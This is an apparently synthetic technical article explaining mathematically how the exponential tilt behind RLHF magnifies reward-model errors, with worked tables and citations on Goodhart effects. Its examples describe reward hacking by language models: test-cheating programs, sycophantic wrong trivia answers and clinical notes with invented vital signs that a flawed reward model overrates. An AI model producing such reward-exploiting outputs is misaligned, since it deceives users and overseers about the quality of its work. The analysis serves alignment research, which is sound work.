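# Why exponential reward tilting amplifies the largest reward-model errors first

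## The exponential tilt and the reward model's error

Exponential reward tilting is a way to steer a language model towards outputs that people prefer. For a given prompt, the language model assigns each possible output y a probability π0(y), and a separate reward model assigns it a score r(y). The tilt multiplies each probability by exp(r(y)/β), where β is positive, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. A larger β weakens the effect of the scores. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method for turning a raw language model into an assistant, aims at this same distribution, as do several methods that choose among the model's outputs without changing its weights.

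The reward model's scores are estimates of what people want, and some are wrong. Any error in a score enters the exponent with the rest of the score.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Annotators often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. Developers therefore usually train reward models on comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, two replies, and a label for the reply the annotator preferred. To build the reward model, they commonly take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that returns a single number.

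They then fit that number with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A score difference of 0 gives both replies even odds of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Training fits the network by maximum likelihood, minimizing the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If the scores are a linear function of fixed features of the text, this is logistic regression on the differences between the two replies' features.

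Comparisons determine the scores only up to an additive constant. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same number to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. It also leaves the tilted distribution unchanged, because rescaling the probabilities to sum to one cancels the constant.

Comparisons also give imprecise estimates of large reward differences. Widening the reward gap between two replies from 5 to 10 moves the predicted preference from 99.3% to 99.995%, and telling those figures apart would take hundreds of direct comparisons between such replies. The tilt is far more sensitive to the same widening, which at β = 1 multiplies the relative probability of the two replies by e^5, or about 150.

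### Where the scores go wrong

Let v(y) stand for the true value of an output, meaning what people actually want from it, and let e(y) stand for the reward model's error. Then

r(y) = v(y) + e(y)

The reward model overrates an output when e is positive and underrates it when e is negative. An error shared by all outputs for a prompt is harmless for the same reason a constant shift is, so only differences in error between outputs matter.

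The comparisons cover only replies that somebody sampled, typically from the base model (the model before any reward was applied). *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains why this leads to errors on other replies. A reward network generally cannot match human judgement exactly, so fitting finds the best approximation for the replies in the dataset, which is generally not the best one for a different set. More comparisons of the same kind do not help, because even with unlimited data the fit settles on the approximation that is best for those kinds of replies.

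Their toy example shows the failure. A "reply" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy function of the point, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, fitted to points scattered around the centre. The network ranks pairs of points near the centre accurately. As training moves the sampled points outwards, the network's accuracy drops quickly, and the true reward rises for a while and then falls, which is called over-optimization. When they refitted the network to data weighted towards the newer points, training could continue, and after three rounds it came close to the best solution.

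The same paper's language-model results are weaker evidence for this cause. In one set of summarization runs, judged by a large reward model instead of humans, the refitting method beat the reference summaries 71.7% of the time, against 59.6% for ordinary training. But a run that kept the original reward model and changed only the penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model reached 67.5%. The team had also flattened the weights so much that they were probably close to equal. The toy example shows the mechanism, but it is harder to tell from these results how much of the trouble in real language models comes from it.

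*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses the term "reward-model generalization gap" for the difference in a reward model's predictive quality between training replies and optimized ones. It notes that a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality. That rule could work well on replies of ordinary length but badly on a reply padded to several pages. Reward models can also score unfamiliar text too high. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that leading reward models gave high scores to replies with no punctuation or with random text in the middle.

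There is a limit to how fast the average error can grow. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, define the error just as above and prove that

|average of e after optimization| ≤ √(1 + χ²) · (root-mean-square error on the training distribution)

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the variance of the factor by which optimization changes each output's probability, measured on the training distribution. The proof rewrites the new average as a weighted average over the old distribution and applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Suppose the typical error is 0.05 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. If χ² is 99, the average error after optimization could be as large as 0.5. This is an upper bound, and the actual average may be lower because errors of opposite sign may cancel. But a low error on the training distribution guarantees little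 once optimization has moved the outputs far from that distribution.

### The objective and its optimum

The exponential form is not an arbitrary choice. It is the exact answer to a common optimization problem, which asks for a high score without too large a departure from the base model. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a new distribution π is

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y))

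The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Its unit is the nat when the logarithms are natural. Moving all the probability onto one output that the base model produces once in a thousand tries gives a divergence of log 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

The objective is the expected reward minus β times this divergence:

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β · KL(π‖π0)

Researchers give different reasons for the KL penalty. According to Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, its main purpose in RLHF is to limit the damage from reward-model errors by keeping outputs close to those on which the reward model was reliable. Without the penalty, the best policy produces only the top-scored output. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that nobody would want this from a language model even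 if the reward were perfect. Because their reason for the penalty doesn't depend on reward-model errors, it leaves open how well the penalty guards against them.

Finding the optimum takes a few lines. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short version of the proof. Put both terms under one expectation:

J(π) = −β · E_π[log π(y) − log π0(y) − r(y)/β]

= −β · E_π[log(π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)))]

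The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one. Let Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) be its sum, and define

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z

Substituting gives

J(π) = −β · KL(π‖π*) + β · log Z

The last term does not depend on π, and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*, so the exponential tilt π* is the unique optimum. It is optimal for the score r regardless of how r relates to v, because the derivation does not assume that r is accurate.

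### The tilt as Bayesian updating

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule. The base model is the prior, which describes which outputs are plausible before any evidence about quality. The factor exp(r(y)/β) is the evidence, Z is the normalizing constant, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

In their appendix, they take the reading literally by setting β = 1 and treating r(y) as the log of the probability that a text y is inoffensive. Then exp(r(y)) is that probability, and the tilted distribution is exactly the base model conditioned on its output being inoffensive. This requires r(y) to be zero or below, because it is a log-probability. Any reward with an upper limit can be shifted to meet this condition, since subtracting a constant from the reward doesn't change the tilted distribution. Other values of β raise the probability to the power 1/β, so setting β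 = 1/2 is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

Korbak and colleagues also use this picture to distinguish specifying the wrong target from approximating the right target badly. An error in r is a failure of specification. Bayes' rule does not discount a score from a region where the reward model has little data, and a better approximation only reproduces the mistaken target more faithfully.

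In practice, though, π* can only be approximated. Training with a KL penalty searches for network weights whose distribution comes close to π*, but there may be no weights that match it exactly. Sampling from π* directly is also impractical. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that choosing even one next token correctly would require summing over every possible continuation of the text.

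Sampling methods therefore work with a finite set of candidates. Soft best-of-n draws n complete outputs from the base model and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r/β), while best-of-n keeps the one with the highest score. Sequential Monte Carlo decoding extends a population of partial outputs, copying those with high weights and dropping those with low weights as it goes.

### The two limits, and a warning about β

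For any two outputs a and b, the tilt gives

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π0(a)/π0(b)) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

As β grows without limit, the exponential factor approaches 1 and the tilted distribution approaches the base model. As β shrinks to zero, the factor grows without limit whenever a outscores b, so all the probability moves to the top-scored output. If several outputs tie for the top score, they share the probability in proportion to their base probabilities.

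A made-up example with three possible outputs shows the transition from one limit to the other. The outputs have base probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

| β | Common output, reward 0 | Uncommon output, reward 1 | Rare output, reward 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
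| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The limit at zero is more drastic for a real language model than it appears in the table. Ackermann and colleagues observe that the standard final layer of a language model gives every string of tokens a probability above zero. The top-scored output is therefore the maximum over all strings, including kinds of text that no annotator compared.

Papers define β differently, and the difference can reverse a result. Korbak and colleagues and Kwa and colleagues multiply the KL term by β, as above, and Liu and colleagues do the same but write it as τ. Khalaf and colleagues multiply the KL term by 1/λ, so their λ is 1/β. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) multiply the KL term by 1/β, which makes the weight exp(βr), but they still call β a temperature. As β goes to infinity, their soft best-of-n becomes plain best-of-n,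 whereas under the convention above it would become the base model. From here on, a larger β always means a weaker tilt, the tilt strength is t = 1/β, and results from papers with the inverse convention are converted to match.

### Two kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with a goal once people optimize for the measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law, two of which require only selection on an imperfect score. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on a noisy proxy also selects for the noise, so the true value of the selected items falls short of their scores. In extremal Goodhart, selection pushes into a region where the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds.

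Manheim and Garrabrant consider the regressional effect unavoidable for any inexact measure, and they connect the extremal effect with out-of-sample prediction in machine learning. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the two effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply. A reward model is susceptible to both effects because annotators' inconsistent choices leave noise in its scores even for familiar replies, and its scores for unfamiliar replies are extrapolations.

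The tilt depends only on the score, so two outputs with the same score receive the same weight, even if one score reflects quality and the other is a mistake. Which of the reward model's errors does the tilt magnify, and does magnifying them make the outputs worse?

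## How the exponential weight multiplies errors

Substituting r = v + e into the formula for the odds of two outputs separates the effect of quality from the effect of the reward model's mistakes:

π*(a)/π*(b) = (π0(a)/π0(b)) · exp((v(a) − v(b))/β) · exp((e(a) − e(b))/β)

The product of the first two factors on the right is the odds that a perfect reward model would produce, and the last factor is the effect of the reward model's error. If the model scores b correctly and overrates a by e, the last factor is exp(e/β).

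| Overrated by | β = 2 | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 20 | 403 |
| 6 | 20 | 403 | about 163,000 |

Doubling β halves the exponent, so it takes the square root of the factor. Halving β squares the factor, which increases it much more for large errors than for small ones. Going from β = 1 to β = 0.5 multiplies the factor by less than three for an error of 1 and by about 400 for an error of 6.

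Values of β well below 1 occur in practice. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports training runs with KL coefficients from 0.01 to 0.1, and at β = 0.1 an error of 1 multiplies a response's weight by about 22,000. These numbers do not transfer between reward models, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Training may also stop well short of the tilted distribution.

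*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies the same odds formula to image generators. It attributes the harm to pairs of images that the proxy ranks wrongly and treats correctly ranked pairs as harmless. That seems too lenient. If a is better than b by 1 and the reward model overrates a by 3, then at β = 1 the tilt multiplies the odds of a over b by 55 instead of 2.7, so a is still correctly favored but b nearly disappears.

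Outputs with equal scores keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model, at every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that, with pass/fail rewards, this limits how common cheating outputs can become. Suppose 20% of the base model's programs for some prompt pass a set of tests, and 5% of those passing programs cheat. Cheating programs then make up 1% of the base model's outputs. A strong tilt can raise this share to 5% but no further, because cheating programs remain 5% of those that pass. Graded rewards have no such limit, because a cheating program can score higher than every honest one.

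### Overrating and underrating

At β = 1, an error of +6 multiplies an output's weight by 403 and an error of −6 divides it by 403, but the consequences are very different. Suppose a group of outputs has a base probability of 1%. However badly the reward model underrates the group, the tilt can only remove that 1%, and the remaining outputs keep the correct odds relative to each other. If the reward model overrates the group by enough, the group gets nearly all of the probability.

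Underrating can still do a lot of harm when the lost outputs were the best ones. Suppose a group with 1% of the base model's probability is better than the rest by 6. At β = 1 it should get about 80% of the probability, but an error of −6 leaves it at 1%. The tilted model misses that improvement but is no worse than the base model. Underrating most of the good outputs at once is more serious, but because only differences in error matter, this is equivalent to overrating the bad ones.

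*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model in which this asymmetry can be calculated exactly. It assumes that true values under the base model are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model's scores are spread the same way but assigned to the wrong outputs. An output scored u gets a weight proportional to exp(u/β). The KL divergence from the base model depends only on β, so reward models with different mistakes can be compared at the same divergence.

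At β = 0.1, the paper's formula gives an average true value of 0.900 for a correct reward model. Reversing the reward model's order for the worse half of the outputs lowers the average only to 0.898, while reversing it for the better half lowers the average to 0.595. In the paper's curves, a reward model that ranks the top tenth correctly comes close to the best possible win rate at moderate divergence, even when it misgrades most of the rest.

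This result assumes that each score corresponds to a single level of true value, so a reward model that ranks the top tenth correctly cannot also give a poor output a top score. A real reward model can do both, so the accuracy that matters is among the outputs with high *scores*, which include any poor outputs that the reward model has badly overrated.

### Size against rarity

A large error factor has little effect on the whole distribution if the output was extremely unlikely to begin with. Consider an overrated group with base probability ε, whose reward exceeds that of ordinary outputs by M because of error. Its share after the tilt is

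ε·exp(M/β) / (1 − ε + ε·exp(M/β))

The share reaches one half when exp(M/β) = (1 − ε)/ε. For small ε this happens near

β = M/ln(1/ε)

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a simplified model of this kind, with one good output and a set of rare bad outputs that all receive the same undeserved margin. The exact threshold, with (1 − ε)/ε inside the logarithm, is part of the paper's condition for when optimization pressure is enough to expose the error.

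They also measured the effect in a case where they could compute the tilt exactly. A language model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a belief in a wrong answer, and it could output only the correct answer or the user's. The same model, separately instructed to reward agreement with the user, also served as the reward model. The base model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. Tilting at β = 0.25 raised this to 37.7%, multiplying the odds of a wrong answer by about 19. If every wrong answer had the same score advantage, an advantage of about 0.73 would produce this increase, and wrong answers would make up half of all answers at a β of about 0.21.

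When the reward model overrates several groups of outputs, the group with the largest error can also be the rarest. Suppose that all outputs have the same true value and that ordinary outputs have a reward of 0. The reward model overrates 1% of the outputs by 4, and one output in a million by 10.

| β | Ordinary outputs | 1% group, overrated by 4 | One-in-a-million group, overrated by 10 | Average reward | KL divergence (nats) |
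|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 99% | 1% | 0.0001% | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1 | 64% | 35% | 1.4% | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 54% | 10% | 3.1 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | under 1% | 6% | 94% | 9.6 | 13.0 |

As β falls, the smaller error has the greater effect at first. At β = 1, the larger error has an error factor of about 22,000, compared with 55 for the smaller one, but its group is 10,000 times rarer and holds only 1.4% of the probability. By β = 0.5, the group with the larger error holds more probability than the group with the smaller one.

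With t = 1/β, the log of a group's weight is M·t − ln(1/ε), a straight line in t. The line starts lower for a rarer group and rises faster for a more overrated one. The log weight of ordinary outputs stays near zero, so a group outweighs them once t exceeds ln(1/ε)/M. In the example, this happens at β = 0.87 for the 1% group and at β = 0.72 for the rarer one. The two groups have equal weight at β = 0.65, and at lower β the more overrated group has more.

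"Largest errors first" holds exactly only among outputs with equal base probability and equal true value. Otherwise, as β falls, overrated groups overtake ordinary outputs in descending order of M/ln(1/ε). Because of the logarithm, rarity only weakly offsets a higher reward. A group that is ten times rarer needs only 2.3β more reward to keep the same weight, or a little over 1 at β = 0.5.

Very rare groups also come to dominate the outputs abruptly as β falls. If the one-in-a-million group were the only overrated one, its share would rise from 2% at β = 1 to about 95% at β = 0.6. Someone who found the outputs acceptable at β = 1 would have little warning that a modest further reduction would change them so much.

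### When scores are less reliable for some outputs

The groups so far each had a single error, but errors usually vary from one output to the next. Suppose that within some class of outputs the errors are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation s, and unrelated to true value. The class then gains, on average, a factor of

E[exp(e/β)] = exp(s²/(2β²))

This follows from completing the square. The Gaussian density contributes −e²/(2s²) to the exponent and the tilt contributes e/β. Their sum equals −(e − s²/β)²/(2s²) + s²/(2β²). The first term is the exponent of another Gaussian, centred on s²/β, and the second is the log of the factor.

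| Spread of error s | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.13 | 1.65 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2,981 |

A class of outputs whose reward errors average zero still gains weight, because the exponential function is convex. At β = 1, overrating an output by 2 multiplies its weight by 7.4, and underrating it by 2 multiplies its weight by about 0.14, for an average factor of 3.8.

An equivalent description is that the tilt treats the class as if its reward were higher by s²/(2β). Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive this bonus for a single output whose reward is uncertain. They start from the Bayesian reading of the tilt and average the evidence, exp(r/β), over the possible values of r. The result is that uncertainty raises the effective reward, which is the opposite of caution. For errors that are not Gaussian, they expand the effective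 reward as a series:

mean + variance/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) + κ₄/(24β³) + …

Here κ₃ is the third central moment, and κ₄ measures how heavy the tails are compared with a Gaussian. κ₃ is positive when large overratings are more common than equally large underratings. Each further term has another power of β in the denominator, so only the mean matters at large β, and rare extreme errors matter more as β shrinks.

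The factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled only if every class of outputs has the same spread of error. Reward models are probably less reliable on some outputs than on others, and *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) models this by giving each output's Gaussian error its own variance. With a spread of 0.5 on familiar replies and 2 on unfamiliar ones, the tilt increases the weight of unfamiliar replies relative to familiar ones by a factor of 6.5 at β = 1 and about 1,800 at β = 0.5. Halving β raises this factor to the fourth power, rather than squaring it as it would for a single fixed error, because β is squared in the formula.

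Very few outputs produce most of such a gain. For s = 2 and β = 0.5, the shifted Gaussian is centred on an error of 8, so half of the class's new weight falls on the roughly one in 30,000 outputs that are overrated by more than 8. A few thousand samples from the class would usually include none of these outputs, so an estimate of the factor from those samples would be far too low.

The Gaussian case is an instance of a more general formula. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) splits the reward into a true part and a spurious part, written here as v and e, and shows that the spurious part adds an extra tilt to the correct one. The combined tilt multiplies the total probability of all outputs with true value v by exp(v/β) times the average of exp(e/β) among those outputs, then rescales the results to sum to 1. If that average is the same at every v, the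 distribution of true value is the same as a perfect reward model would produce. If the average is larger at low v, the error works against the correct tilt.

### How averages change with the tilt strength

A few standard formulas describe what happens as the tilt gets stronger. For a tilt of strength t, define

K(t) = ln E₀[exp(t·r)]

where E₀ is the average under the base model. K is the log of the normalizing constant Z. Writing E_t, Var_t and Cov_t for the mean, variance and covariance under the tilt π_t of strength t, we have:

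- K′(t) = E_t[r]
- K″(t) = Var_t(r)
- KL(π_t‖π0) = t·K′(t) − K(t)
- d/dt E_t[f] = Cov_t(f, r), for any quantity f that depends on the output

The tilted average of f is E₀[f·exp(t·r)] / E₀[exp(t·r)]. Differentiating it with respect to t gives E_t[f·r] − E_t[f]·E_t[r], which is the covariance of f and r under the tilt. Setting f = r gives the formula for K″. The KL formula follows from averaging the log of the reweighting factor, t·r − K(t), under the tilt. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, shows that the KL formula and the convexity of K can be derived without calculus, from one algebraic identity and the fact that KL divergence is never negative.

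A variance cannot be negative, so the average proxy reward never falls as t increases. The KL divergence never falls either, since its derivative is t·Var_t(r). True value has no such guarantee. Setting f = v gives

d/dt E_t[v] = Cov_t(v, r) = Var_t(v) + Cov_t(v, e)

In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) use this to find the point where harder optimization begins to hurt. The average true value rises exactly as long as true value and proxy reward are positively correlated among outputs from the current tilted distribution. A positive correlation under the base model guarantees only that a small initial tilt helps.

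The covariance formula also explains the three-group table. If f equals 1 for outputs in some group and 0 for all others, its average is the group's share, and the formula becomes

d/dt (share) = share · (the group's reward − E_t[r])

As β increases, a group's share grows as long as its reward is above the current average. The share of the 1% group peaks at about 56% near β = 0.75, where the average reward reaches 4. Beyond that point, the rarer group raises the average above 4, so the 1% group's share shrinks even though its error factor is still increasing.

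For weak tilts the formulas reduce to a simple rule. The gain in true value is about t·Cov₀(v, r) and the KL divergence is about t²·Var₀(r)/2. Eliminating t gives

gain in true value ≈ √2 · (correlation of v and r) · (standard deviation of v) · √KL

where the correlation and standard deviation are those under the base model. Bakshi and Bose tested the rule on simulated robots. Their planner draws 256 candidate action sequences around a policy copied from recorded behaviour, scores each with a learned reward, and weights it by exp(score/β). The initial slope predicted by the rule matched the measured one to within 6% in eleven of thirteen settings.

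### Accuracy on base-model outputs is the wrong test

The natural way to check a reward model is to compare its scores with human judgement on a sample of the base model's outputs. An identity from 2026 shows what this check leaves out. Karczewski, Blohm and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising*, calculate how far the tilt by an approximate reward ends up from the tilt by the true one. For s between 0 and 1, let π_s be the tilt by v + s·e, so that s = 0 gives the true tilt and s = 1 gives the proxy's. In the notation used here, their result is

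KL(proxy's tilt ‖ true tilt) = (1/β²) · ∫₀¹ s · Var_s(e) ds

where Var_s(e) is the variance of the error under π_s. The proof applies the calculus above to the path from one tilt to the other. Let A(s) = ln E₀[exp((v + s·e)/β)]. Its second derivative is Var_s(e)/β², the divergence equals A(0) − A(1) + A′(1), and integration by parts turns that into the integral.

Dandapanthula and colleagues derive the same integral and connect it to the objective that the tilt is supposed to maximize. The divergence multiplied by β equals the loss in KL-penalized true value from optimizing the proxy instead of the true value.

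The integral contains the error's variance under distributions that the true value and the error have already tilted, not its variance under the base model. If v and r are jointly Gaussian under the base model, however, Karczewski and colleagues show that the error has the same variance under every intermediate tilt. The divergence is then Var₀(e)/(2β²), which can be estimated from base-model outputs.

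Rare overrated groups are very far from that case. If the one-in-a-million group, overrated by 10, is the only misrated group and all true values are equal, the error variance under the base model is about 0.0001. The root-mean-square error is then 0.01, so the reward model looks almost perfect. At β = 0.5, the Gaussian formula gives a divergence of 0.0002 nats, but the actual divergence is 13.8 nats. The group's share reaches one half at s = 0.69 along the path, where the error variance is 25, or 250,000 times its value under the base model.

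*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) evaluates a fitted reward by the true value of the tilted policy rather than by the reward's prediction error on the base distribution. This evaluation requires labels for the outputs that the tilt weights most heavily, and samples from the base model seldom include those outputs.

In a trivia experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues corrected the reward model by replacing its score with the truth on every question-answer pair they had labelled. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the base model, the tilted model was still wrong more than 33% of the time, because 97% of the labels were for correct answers. They then drew answers from a distribution that weights each output by the highest probability it could have under any reward close to the current one. Half of those draws were wrong answers, and 256 labels reduced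 the error rate to 2.1%. Labelling both answers to every question took about 450 draws from this distribution, compared with more than 14,000 from the base model.

The second experiment used ordinary training, so it tests the idea under less exact conditions. The model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and the reward model overrated notes with invented vital signs. Another language model revised the scoring instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. When those eight came from the base model, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% during training. When they came from the alternative distribution, the share ended at 1.0%. A large language model judged the notes' quality instead of physicians, which leaves some doubt about the quality scores, but less about the count of invented measurements.

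Accuracy on held-out comparisons, the figure developers most often have, can mislead in the same way. Bakshi and Bose trained one reward model on 300 comparisons that one of them had labelled blind. It was right on 97% of held-out comparisons, the best result of any model they trained. But at every β of 0.1 or below, the robot that used it failed to open a drawer in all 20 runs, while the copied policy it started from succeeded in 10 out of 10. The problem seemed to lie in 55 pairs that the labeller had found too close to call. When the reward model was trained on only the other 245 pairs, even in their true order, the robot never opened the drawer under a strong tilt. With all 300 pairs in their true order, the robot opened it in 6 runs out of 10.

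## Independent noise: what it costs and what it leaves intact

An amplified error does not always make the outputs worse. In the simplest case the error is independent of true value under the base model, which means that good, mediocre and poor outputs all have the same distribution of errors. The exponential weight then splits into two factors,

exp(t·(v + e)) = exp(t·v) · exp(t·e)

and the tilt acts on true value and error separately. If p(v) and q(e) are their distributions under the base model, the tilted distribution of the pair is

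[p(v)·exp(t·v)/Z_v] · [q(e)·exp(t·e)/Z_e]

where Z_v and Z_e make each bracket sum to one. The bracket for v is exactly what a perfect reward model would produce at the same β. Noise of any size leaves it unchanged, provided that Z_e is finite, which very heavy-tailed error can prevent.

Suppose half of the outputs are good (v = 1) and half are poor (v = 0), and the reward model overrates half of each group by 3 and underrates the rest by 3. At β = 1, the overrated outputs get 99.8% of the probability, but good outputs still get 73%, the same as they would without errors. This is because the noise raises good and poor outputs equally, so an overrated good output still scores 1 more than an overrated poor one.

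The same holds for the one-in-a-million group overrated by 10, if the group contains the same mix of good and poor outputs as everything else. At β = 0.5, nearly every output comes from that group, but the average quality is still what it would be with a perfect reward model.

The noise increases the KL divergence. Since v and e remain independent after the tilt, the total divergence is the sum of the divergence from tilting v and the divergence from tilting e, and tilting e does not improve quality. In the example with errors of ±3, the noise raises the total from 0.11 to 0.79 nats.

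### The cost in the Gaussian case

Let v and e be independent Gaussians with standard deviations σv and σe. Tilting a Gaussian moves its mean by t times its variance and leaves its spread alone, as completing the square showed for the error. Moving the mean of a Gaussian with variance σ² by m gives a KL divergence of m²/(2σ²). Therefore:

- the true value rises by t·σv²
- the error rises by t·σe²
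- the KL divergence is t²·(σv² + σe²)/2

With σv = 1, σe = 2 and β = 1, the reward model's score rises by 5, of which 1 is real gain and 4 is error. The KL divergence is 2.5 nats, compared with 0.5 for a perfect reward model. Limiting the KL divergence to 0.5 nats with the noisy reward model requires a β of about 2.24, which reduces the true gain to 0.45.

| Noise σe (with σv = 1) | True gain at β = 1 | KL at β = 1 (nats) | β that gives KL = 0.5 | True gain at KL = 0.5 |
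|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.5 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1 | 8.5 | 4.12 | 0.24 |

Whether the extra divergence is harmful depends on why the KL penalty is there. If moving away from the base model is bad in itself, the right measure is true value minus β times KL. At β = 1 and σe = 2, this is 1 − 2.5 = −1.5, which is worse than leaving the base model unchanged. If the penalty is only there to guard against reward-model errors, and those errors are independent of quality, the extra 2 nats don't reduce quality.

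### How much a KL budget buys

The last column of the table follows from the earlier rule for weak tilts. For jointly Gaussian v and r the rule is exact at every tilt strength, because tilting leaves their variances and covariance unchanged:

true gain = (correlation of v and r) · σv · √(2·KL)

With independent noise, the correlation is σv/√(σv² + σe²), which is 0.45 when σv = 1 and σe = 2. Achieving the same true gain as a perfect reward model then takes five times the divergence (1/0.45² ≈ 5).

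A perfect reward model achieves a gain of σv·√(2·KL), and no other distribution over outputs can achieve more at the same KL divergence. Mroueh (2024) proves this bound in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* for any quantity whose tails under the base model are no heavier than a Gaussian's. The correlation between v and r is therefore the fraction of the best possible gain that a noisy reward model delivers.

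*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) adds a correction proportional to KL for non-Gaussian distributions. For independent noise, this correction is negative when true value is symmetric and the noise is skewed towards large overratings, because such noise produces more KL divergence at the same tilt strength. A plot of true gain against √KL can therefore bend downwards from a straight line even though the noise does not change the true gain at any β.

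Actual training may produce a smaller gain than the formula predicts. In a small training experiment that Choi and colleagues scored with a separate reward model, the gain was about half what the exponential tilt would achieve at the same divergence.

### The regressional identity

The Gaussian case also shows how much to expect from a single high score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for independent Gaussian v and e:

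E[v | r] = E[v] + (r − E[r]) · Var(v)/(Var(v) + Var(e))

To derive it, set both means to zero and fix the score at r, so the error is r − v. The density of v is then proportional to exp(−v²/(2σv²) − (r − v)²/(2σe²)). The exponent is quadratic in v, so the density is Gaussian, with its peak at v = r·σv²/(σv² + σe²). Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for non-Gaussian noise within a narrow enough range.

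With σv = 1 and σe = 2 the slope is 0.2, so an output that scores 5 above average is on average only 1 better in true value. This matches the tilt at β = 1, which raised the average score by 5 and the true value by 1. The two match because the tilt gives equal weight to outputs with equal scores, which leaves the average true value at each score unchanged. Any other selection method that uses only the score would also turn a fifth of its proxy gain into true gain.

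*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) uses the same assumptions to relate a reward model's accuracy on pairs of replies to the true value lost, with regressional Goodhart as the only effect. If v and r are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, the chance of ranking a random pair correctly is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Slopes of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 correspond to accuracies of 65%, 75% and 85%. A reward model with 75% accuracy would therefore overstate its gains by a factor of two, even if its errors were purely independent noise.

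### Why the curve cannot turn down

Regressional Goodhart makes true value rise more slowly than the score, but it does not make true value fall. The derivative of the average true value with respect to the tilt strength t is Var_t(v) + Cov_t(v, e). Independent errors stay independent at every tilt strength, so the covariance is always zero, leaving only the variance, which is never negative. If true value has an upper limit, its average levels off near that limit, because outputs close to the best possible differ little in quality.

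In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about individual scores. If true value lies in a bounded range and the logarithm of the error's density never curves upwards, as with Gaussian noise, then expected true value never falls as the score rises, whatever the distribution of true value. For Gaussian noise, the slope of expected true value at a given score is the variance of true value among outputs with that score, divided by the noise variance σe².

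Kwa and colleagues prove that if v has no upper limit, and v and e are independent and light-tailed (large values become rarer at least exponentially fast), then the average true value grows without bound as β goes to zero.

Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement. As they optimized a smaller reward model, the gold score first rose and then fell. Independent Gaussian noise cannot produce that fall, so they concluded that either the noise violated those assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work. They thought extremal Goodhart was the main cause.

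### Fixing β or fixing the KL budget

If two teams tested the same reward model with noise of σe = 2, the team that kept β at 1 would find that the noise has no effect on quality, while the team that kept the divergence at 0.5 nats would find that it removes more than half of the gain.

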